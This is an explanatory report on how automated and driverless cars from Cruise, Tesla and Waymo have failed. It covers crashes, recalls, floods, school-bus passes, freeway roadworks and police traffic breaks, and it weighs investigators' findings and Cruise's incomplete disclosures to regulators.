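Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the crash an "edge case" the next day. One car rarely throws a pedestrian in front of another, but a person who has just been hit by a car could easily be underneath it, and designers who let a car move after a collision have to provide for that. The car's movement after the collision is a better example of brittleness in Woods's sense than the lost tracking, because fallbacks are supposed to limit the damage when perception fails, and this one set a stationary car moving again.

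### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent had concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. But Exponent's own summary calls the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane a contributing factor, and says only that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

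That last claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her completely if the software had requested braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it later struck her, going by the recorded speeds, and it needed about 7 metres to halt at the average deceleration of its actual stop. It could have avoided her by stopping because someone had just been run down in the next lane, without predicting where she would fall.

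Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt, which adds up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, this sum is too pessimistic about braking. By Exponent's own deadline, a driver who responded to the first impact in two seconds would just have stopped in time, though most drivers in its range would not have. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, holding the car to a human's reaction time in one place and excusing it as an immature robot in another. Companies promote these cars partly on their fast reactions, so comparing this one with a human driver doesn't settle whether it performed acceptably.

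Koopman thinks the car could have avoided the first impact in several ways. For example, it could have slowed down during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was crossing its lane. Instead it sped up by about 8 mph, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He cites a California law that requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action "as necessary" for the person's safety. Cruise could reply that slowing wasn't necessary, since she did leave the lane in time, as predicted. But a slower car would have had more room to stop when she came back.

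Koopman also suggests that the car could have braked the instant the pedestrian landed in its lane. The software took about half a second to respond, so the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Of his suggestions, this is the weakest way to avoid hitting her at all, because Exponent's deadline allows for delay in the brakes but not for time to recognise the hazard. Koopman accepts that some delay is unavoidable and that designers must weigh faster braking against false alarms, as Uber's designers did. Even a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries. His strongest suggestion, and the one Exponent's timings support, is that the car could have reacted to the collision in the next lane.

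The timeline does not show that the car predicted a collision as early as Cummings says. She writes that it did so at least seven seconds before the woman was hit, and sped up as it approached the predicted point. The car did speed up, but at 7.7 seconds before the impact, the software predicted only that the woman would cross the car's lane. At 4.8 seconds, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

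Cummings concludes that self-driving cars cannot drive defensively by imagining what might happen next. Exponent's account fits that conclusion better than her own, because in hers the car predicted the danger but did not respond. Her explanation for the dragging, that computer vision "has no memory", is less convincing. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and used stored tracks to decide where the impact was, but its record of her was wrong at that moment.

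*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) suggests that the failure to foresee crashes is not unique to Cruise, and that training can reduce it. The paper compares programs that generate possible continuations of a traffic scene. Given scenes that were about to end in an accident, two existing programs generated a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of their continuations. Half a second before the collision, a new program trained on accident videos generated one in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for similar footage without an accident. Half a second would still have been too late in San Francisco, where the car needed at least 0.78 seconds.

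### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked at a centre in Arizona and did not watch the cars continuously. After the impact, the car sent the centre a three-second video. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already begun to pull over by the time the video appeared on the staff's screens. Staff had a live connection within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. Notes from Cruise's later interviews record that one operator saw her land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another saw the car pulling over.

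It is less clear whether the operators understood at once that the pedestrian was under the car, though Koopman thinks they seemed to. Quinn Emanuel could not check, because Cruise had laid off much of its staff by the time the firm learned of these two operators. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. They could not have prevented the start of the manoeuvre, because the software began it without their input.

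Information about the crash then spread slowly within Cruise. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise ever did. Cruise first graded the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. At least one contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. But it was 3:45 a.m. before a Cruise director, using the remote centre's data, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 employees.

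### What Cruise disclosed

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting them. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the company said its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". Cruise posted this before its executives knew about the dragging, but it was misleading even about the first impact, because the car had lost little speed. Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman, and its press staff kept repeating this into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after the morning meetings. Senior managers had decided against a correction because they feared it would lead to more coverage.

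That day Cruise staff also briefed officials by video call. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. San Francisco's police and fire departments saw it clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours of its meeting, but Cruise left the dragging out of the two written crash reports it filed over the next ten days. Two weeks after the crash, Fortune (2023) still reported that, by NHTSA's account, the car stopped but made contact with the pedestrian.

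The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of an intent to mislead. That finding deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, it did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish which video the department had seen. According to Koopman, staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the regulators did not ask about the dragging. This suggests that staff knew what they were leaving out, though it does not prove that they planned to deceive the regulators.

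The omission also shows a weakness in the public crash files. Anyone who relied on Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA would have counted a collision that a human driver started but missed the dragging, for which the robotaxi was most clearly responsible. The full account became public because city officials had seen the video and a state agency used its power to suspend permits.

Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Vogt and another executive decided against it. A month later the company recalled 950 cars and told NHTSA about the dragging in writing. Vogt resigned, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that GM was withdrawing hundreds of millions of dollars in funding. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent. By January 2024 GM was facing a Justice Department investigation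 (Liedtke, 2024). Koopman cites a press report that the woman was to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

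## How do automated cars fail on obstacles they were not built to expect?

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco hit people, which designers work hardest to prevent. Automated cars have also hit lorry trailers, fire engines, utility poles, chains and a pickup truck on tow, and have driven into floodwater. After each crash, investigators need to know whether the software missed the obstacle, mislabelled it, or detected it and misjudged what to do. The remedy depends on the answer, since better sensors won't help a car that detected the hazard and drove on.

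### Trailers across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. An oncoming lorry turned left across the highway. The car hit the side of the trailer without slowing and passed underneath, losing its roof, and its driver died. The afternoon was clear, and the NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

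Nearly three years later, just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 crashed in much the same way in Delray Beach, Florida. A lorry was pulling out of a farm's driveway at about 11 mph, and the car drove under its trailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched on Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and neither he nor the car braked.

The Williston car's data showed no sign that it had detected any vehicle or object, so this was a missed detection. The Delray Beach car did slightly better. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla explains that the camera software did not consistently detect and track the lorry, and that its detections never matched the radar data.

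The match mattered because Tesla's emergency braking needed both sensors to agree. Designers who choose this rule accept more missed obstacles in return for far fewer false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one real obstacle in ten, and each report a phantom obstacle on one clear stretch of road in a thousand. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes only when both agree will brake for a phantom on one clear stretch in a million. But it will miss 19 real obstacles in a hundred, nearly twice as many as with either sensor alone.

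Radar is also poor at picking out crossing and stationary objects. It measures how fast an object is moving towards the sensor. To a car travelling at 69 mph, everything stationary ahead appears to approach at 69 mph, including signs, bridges, barriers and parked cars. Older car radars gave little information about height, so an overhead sign could resemble an obstacle in the lane. A car that braked for every such echo would brake constantly, so designers commonly made their software discount these echoes unless the camera confirmed a vehicle. A trailer crossing at a right angle is moving, but not towards the car or away from it, so its echo looks much like a sign's.

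Carmakers had designed emergency braking systems mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the Williston crash, and none said its system was meant to respond to crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA's inquiry, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), covered 43,781 Teslas and closed without finding a defect.

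A system can work as its designers intended and still be brittle. In both crashes, Autopilot held its speed until impact, on roads that Tesla considered unsuitable. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on limited-access highways, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but the software let them switch it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough. The road in Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, and security staff at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out every day. A lorry crossing that road was therefore not rare, even though it was outside Autopilot's operational design domain.

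Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot was safe on such roads if the driver stayed attentive. This fairly describes who is responsible at Level 2, but it is less convincing as a safety measure, since people supervise automation badly, as the Tempe crash also showed. Autopilot checked attention by measuring the driver's force on the steering wheel. In the Delray Beach crash, it had detected no force for 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph it would not have shown a warning until about 25 seconds had passed, enough time for the car to travel more than 770 metres.

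The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action. Slowing down would have been enough. The car hit the 53-foot trailer just behind its midpoint, and the lorry was moving at 11 mph, so the rest of the trailer would have cleared the car's path in roughly two seconds. In both crashes the agency blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way, the car driver for relying too much on the automation, and Tesla's design for letting him do so. For Delray Beach it also blamed NHTSA, which had declined to develop a way of checking that carmakers confine Level 2 systems to suitable roads.

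### Stopped vehicles

Automated cars have also hit stationary obstacles. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a January 2018 crash in which a Tesla Model S ran into a parked fire engine on a Los Angeles freeway. Nobody was hurt. In March 2018, five days after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, another Tesla hit a crash attenuator, a cushioned barrier at the side of a freeway, in Mountain View, California. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes that crash, which was fatal.

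The failure with the fire engine is harder to excuse than those with the trailers, because Tesla had designed its emergency braking to recognise stopped vehicles in the car's own lane. But on radar, a stopped fire engine looks like any other stationary object. If the software received the echo and discounted it, the error was in interpretation rather than detection. Cruise control can make matters worse, because it slows a car behind other traffic and speeds it up again once the lane ahead appears clear. If the vehicle in front changes lanes to avoid a fire engine, the car behind may accelerate towards it.

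NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly struck emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention. The recall treated driver inattention as the problem and did not directly address why the software failed to respond to stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

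Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras, so the rule that camera and radar must agree cannot explain their failures. But they have no backup sensor when visibility is poor. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating the newer software, which Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, this software too is driver assistance when a private owner uses it.

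### Poles, gates and a backwards pickup

Four of Waymo's recalls concern obstacles that its driverless cars failed to avoid.

| Obstacle | Waymo changed the cars | Recall filed | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup truck | December 2023 to January 2024 | February 2024 | 444 |
| Utility pole | May to June 2024 | June 2024 | 672 |
| Gates and chains | November 2024 | May 2025 | 1,212 |
| Floodwater | April 2026 (restrictions only) | May 2026 | 3,791 |

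The growing numbers of recalled cars reflect the growth of Waymo's fleet, not the seriousness of the defects, because a software fault usually affects every car that runs the software. Except in the flood case, Waymo had already repaired the fault by the time the recall put it on the public record.

The most ordinary of these obstacles was a wooden utility pole, which an empty Waymo car hit at about 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. The software had detected the pole but had given it a far too low damage score, an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do. A car needs such an estimate because it should drive over a plastic bag but not over a brick. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists a new map as well as new software in the remedy, which suggests that the stored map was partly at fault, as a stored map was when Cruise's robotaxi rejected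 a safe place to stop.

The cause of the collisions with gates and chains is less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers cars with software older than 7 November 2024. A chain across a driveway returns only a few lidar points and is a thin line in a camera image, so the software could easily have missed it. It could also have detected the chain and treated it as harmless, as it did the pole. Waymo sometimes leaves both explanations open in its filings. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, the company blames wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

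The towed pickup was a much stranger obstacle. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling it backwards and at an angle, across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Both Waymo cars were empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly.

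By this account, Waymo's cars detected the pickup but made an error in predicting its path. Waymo does not say what path the software predicted. The software most likely predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its wheels and bonnet pointed, as vehicles nearly always do, instead of following the tow truck. The mistake resembles Uber's in Tempe, where the software predicted that anything it labelled a bicycle would travel along the lane. In both cases, the software based its prediction more on the type of object than on what the object was visibly doing.

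Waymo's explanation is plausible, but no outside investigator has published a reconstruction to compare it with, as the NTSB did for Uber. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E013*, Waymo reported nothing under the heading for the cause of the defect. The recall affected up to 444 cars, according to KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*.

The second collision is in some ways more informative than the first, because both Waymo cars ran the same software and the second was likely to make the same mistake. Two human drivers might also both misread an odd-looking tow, but for their own reasons, and the second might well have slowed down or looked twice. Sharing software also helped with the repair. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later, and the whole fleet had the new software by 12 January.

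### The creek in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

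The clearest case of a car detecting an obstacle but misjudging it involved floodwater. The software identified the danger, but the car still drove into the water. Floodwater is difficult to judge because the danger depends on its depth, and the surface hides the road underneath. A camera may record much the same brown surface whether the water is ten centimetres deep or a metre.

Slowing down is often a sensible response to an uncertain hazard, since a car that hits something at 15 mph does less damage than one that hits it at 40. But it makes little difference once floodwater is deep and fast enough to carry the car away, so slowing down had almost no value here unless the car then stopped.

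Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in this filing too. But it limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests a possible cause. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so the designers may have made the car less ready to stop there than on a quiet street. Uber had a similar worry when it delayed its car's emergency braking. If so, Waymo's software gave too little weight to the danger of the water compared with the danger of stopping.

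Waymo restricted its cars the same day. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain, but it did not make the software stop the cars for floodwater. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

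### When the water came first

The interim remedy depended on Waymo knowing in advance where floods were likely. On 20 May, two weeks after the filing, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour and stranded several Waymo cars. Waymo said that one car needed recovery and that the flood had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). According to Claims Journal (2026), the recovered car was empty and had got stuck after driving into a flooded road.

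Waymo said the storm was so sudden that streets flooded before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. The company uses other weather information too, but none of it kept the cars out of the water. Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). No weather forecast would predict a burst main, so the car would have to recognise the danger itself.

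Rachel Knudsen was a passenger in a car that got past one pool of water and then drove into another. The Washington Times (2026) quoted her telling a local television station that the car didn't seem to slow down as much as she expected. A passenger's impression is weaker evidence than a log, but hers fits the defect that Waymo had described. Her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Like Cruise's robotaxi, it ran into trouble during a manoeuvre meant to keep people safe.

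Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta for a week. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, it also halted service in four Texas cities, including San Antonio, where the cars had been off the road since late April.

On 18 November 2026, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had been following the forecast for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five Waymo cars still stopped in flooded streets.

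Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The bystander who filmed it said the lane was the shallowest on the street. Another car pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half because it kept reaching flooded streets. Both cars recognised the water and stopped, as the San Antonio car should have done. But the Oak Street car stopped for water that other drivers were getting through, so it also misjudged the hazard, by being too cautious.

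Some of the cars may not have stopped short of the water. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports a disabled Waymo on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard but doesn't establish whether the car drove in or the water rose around it. The accounts also don't say whether Waymo had changed its software since May or was only applying stricter rules. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) presents the stoppages as a sign that the problem might be harder to solve than it looks.

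A flood also strains the support that cars and passengers depend on, because many of them need help at once. The passenger whose car kept pulling over could no longer reach Waymo's support line, and guessed that too many people were calling. Another waited half an hour at a flooded junction before staff got her car into the right-hand lane. Infobae reports that staff manoeuvred it remotely, which seems to conflict with Waymo's statement to a senator that remote staff only give advice. They may have proposed a path that the car then followed.

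### What human drivers do in a flood

People drive into floodwater too. At about 10:35 that morning, a quarter of an hour after the car stopped on Oak Street, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in another part of the city. American forecasters have campaigned for years under the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown" because so many of the country's flood deaths happen in vehicles. Drivers often see the water and go in anyway because they misjudge its depth or persuade themselves that they will get through, so the San Antonio car's error was a familiar human one.

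It is unknown whether Waymo's cars make this error more or less often than people do. A fair comparison would need the number of flooded roads each encountered and the share they drove into, and nobody publishes either figure. People have some advantages, such as being able to judge depth from a half-covered kerb or a parked car's wheels, or to watch whether the vehicle in front gets through. Software could use the same clues if engineers trained it to, and a car with a detailed map could in principle estimate depth by comparing the water's surface with the stored height of the road.

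Waymo can take all its cars off the road at once, which no authority can do with human drivers. When forecasters predicted more heavy rain for San Francisco, the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the storm arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Lurie also asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, but it was the week of Thanksgiving and he could not make them stay home.

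## Why do robotaxis misread school buses, closed lanes and police signals?

Drivers in all 50 American states must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). They have to wait even though there is often room to pass, because a child may be about to cross. A closed freeway lane may also be smooth and empty, and a junction may be clear while a police officer holds the traffic back. A car can detect every object in these scenes and still do the wrong thing if its software doesn't work out what the signs, cones or gestures require. Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, mostly without hitting anything.

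### The school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street beside the right-hand side of the stopped bus. It stopped, then steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front and drove away along the left side. It passed close to children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm.

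According to GearCrushers' *Waymo recalls 3000 robotaxis after failing to stop for school buses*, Waymo told Car and Driver that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were out of view of the car's sensors. That may explain why the car set off, but it is a weaker explanation for the rest of the manoeuvre, which took the car round to the side with the stop arm. A human driver could also have guessed what was happening without seeing the lights, because the school bus had halted and children were stepping off it.

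School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, though Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably passed stopped school buses before. Atlanta's schools had counted six such passes since May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025), and the Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo car was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

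Austin's count is higher partly because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

### Getting out of the bus's way

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for the December recall of 3,067 cars, Waymo traces the fault to a conflict between two rules. A car should wait for a school bus that is loading, but it should also avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. The rules did not cause this problem until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and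 drive on to make room.

On this account, the car had recognised the school bus, or at least a vehicle that deserved priority, but misjudged what the bus was doing. The bus had stopped to let children on or off, so moving would not help.

Waymo changed the software so that making way for other vehicles no longer outranked waiting for a school bus. It installed the change on all its cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. But the conflict between those two rules probably did not cause all the passes. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the two school districts had counted 25 passes by then or soon after. Atlanta's count goes back to May, but the software with the conflict did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. The first pass that Waymo attributes to the conflict happened on the same day as the filmed one in Atlanta.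 However, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, and the filmed car stopped.

The district reported five illegal school bus passes in November after an earlier update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. These do not clearly show that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive it until the 17th. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents in Austin after that date, which are stronger evidence that it failed. Waymo had received its twentieth Austin citation of the school year by 1 December.

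### A question to Michigan

The clearest account of a Waymo car passing a school bus after the repair comes from the NTSB's preliminary report on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up children in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. An empty Waymo car heading east in the lane nearest the middle of the road was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

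The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth car went by in the other eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans.

Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's question. If so, its software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as a sign that the bus was not loading. However, the NTSB gives only the order of events and has not yet determined a cause.

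The events of that morning are hard to fit into a contrast between rigid machines and adaptive people. The software stopped while four human drivers kept going. It then waited and sent a question to a human agent in Michigan, as one would want when a machine is uncertain, and the agent gave the wrong answer. The operator in Tempe had failed to notice a danger while watching a television show, but the agent in Michigan had been asked directly about the one thing that mattered.

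Still, Waymo's designers had decided how much one answer should count. If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have lost a little time. The wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and agents answer such questions wrongly one time in twenty. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

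0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

So even with a fairly reliable agent, there would still be nearly one chance in three that children were boarding. These figures are invented, and the software's own estimate may have been much lower. But a car with reason to suspect a loading school bus could ask a second person or wait until the bus moves. Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software and the remote staff used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped school bus.

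The five human drivers probably knew the rule and either failed to notice the signals or ignored them, so they don't show that people find school buses hard to understand. One morning on one street is also too small a sample to give a rate. Waymo said that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. Koopman disagrees, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he uses what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis to put their record at perhaps ten times worse than people's. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often its cars encountered stopped school buses, a figure that any proper comparison would need.

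Koopman also reports that only 2 per cent of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Comparing that rate with Waymo's repeat citations is a poor test of whether people learn from a fine better than Waymo's software does. One commuter may meet a stopped school bus a few times a month, while Waymo's Austin cars share the same software and together meet far more. A fleet would collect repeat citations even if each of its cars illegally passed stopped buses less often than a typical driver.

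### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance can also fail when no staff are free to answer. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that Waymo's cars stopped at dead signals and in the middle of junctions. Drivers are supposed to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop. Waymo later said that its cars could do this but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first, and that the outage had produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for a reply.

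Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 agents each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests a minute come in, most cars get a quick reply. If a blackout doubles that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another seven and a half minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars block junctions for other traffic, including other Waymo cars.

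On a normal day, one car's need for help is mostly unrelated to another's, so a small staff can support a large fleet. In a blackout, many cars need help at once for the same reason. Waymo could shorten the queue by letting the cars make more decisions without asking staff, but staff would then see fewer of the cars' mistakes. More staff would also help, but Waymo would have to pay them to be idle most of the time.

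### Into the roadworks

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, and within a year both construction and police activity had caused trouble. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, had noted at a press event before the launch that both can be different on freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Sign of the closure | What Waymo's cars did |
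|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Signs at closed ramps | Drove past them into planned roadworks, six times |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Cones | Seven cars drove between the cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Construction closure | Three cars entered |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | Police cars holding back traffic | One car tried to get past |

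After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. The May incidents led it to restrict freeway driving again and recall 3,871 cars. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The second explanation is plausible. Roadworks squeeze traffic into fewer lanes, where merging cars create a collision risk, while the lane behind the cones is empty. If a planner gives a heavy penalty for getting close to merging cars and a light one for crossing a line of cones, it can select the closed lane as the safest path.

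Elliot Slade's account of riding through roadworks in a Waymo car that May would fit this. He recalls in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". His car sped up despite the construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

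Waymo's June update made its cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also made a car slow down when its software detected that it might be in one, which is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

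The new software did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that the department stressed that the incidents had recurred after Waymo's corrective actions. The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

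Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a permanent repair, and it is keeping the cars off freeways until the repair is ready. It imposed a similar restriction after the San Antonio flood. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

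### Orders from the police

The car on Interstate 280 had met a rolling roadblock, which the California Highway Patrol calls a traffic break. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding back the traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. That day the crews were clearing debris. The Waymo car tried to get round the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder, until officers blocked it. It then stayed behind them.

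In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed back because he thought an officer swerving about with the lights on was unlikely to want him to race. He didn't know the rule, but he could guess its purpose from what he knew about police and roads. His response is stronger evidence that people can adapt than the school-bus case is that they can't, because Hogan had to interpret something new, while the Austin drivers only had to obey a familiar signal. But it is only one driver's memory, and it doesn't show how many other newcomers would have tried to overtake.

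When a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights flashing, the officer is ordering every driver behind to stay behind it. Software may correctly detect a slow vehicle, an open lane beside it and a usable shoulder but still miss the order, because overtaking can look reasonable from those facts alone.

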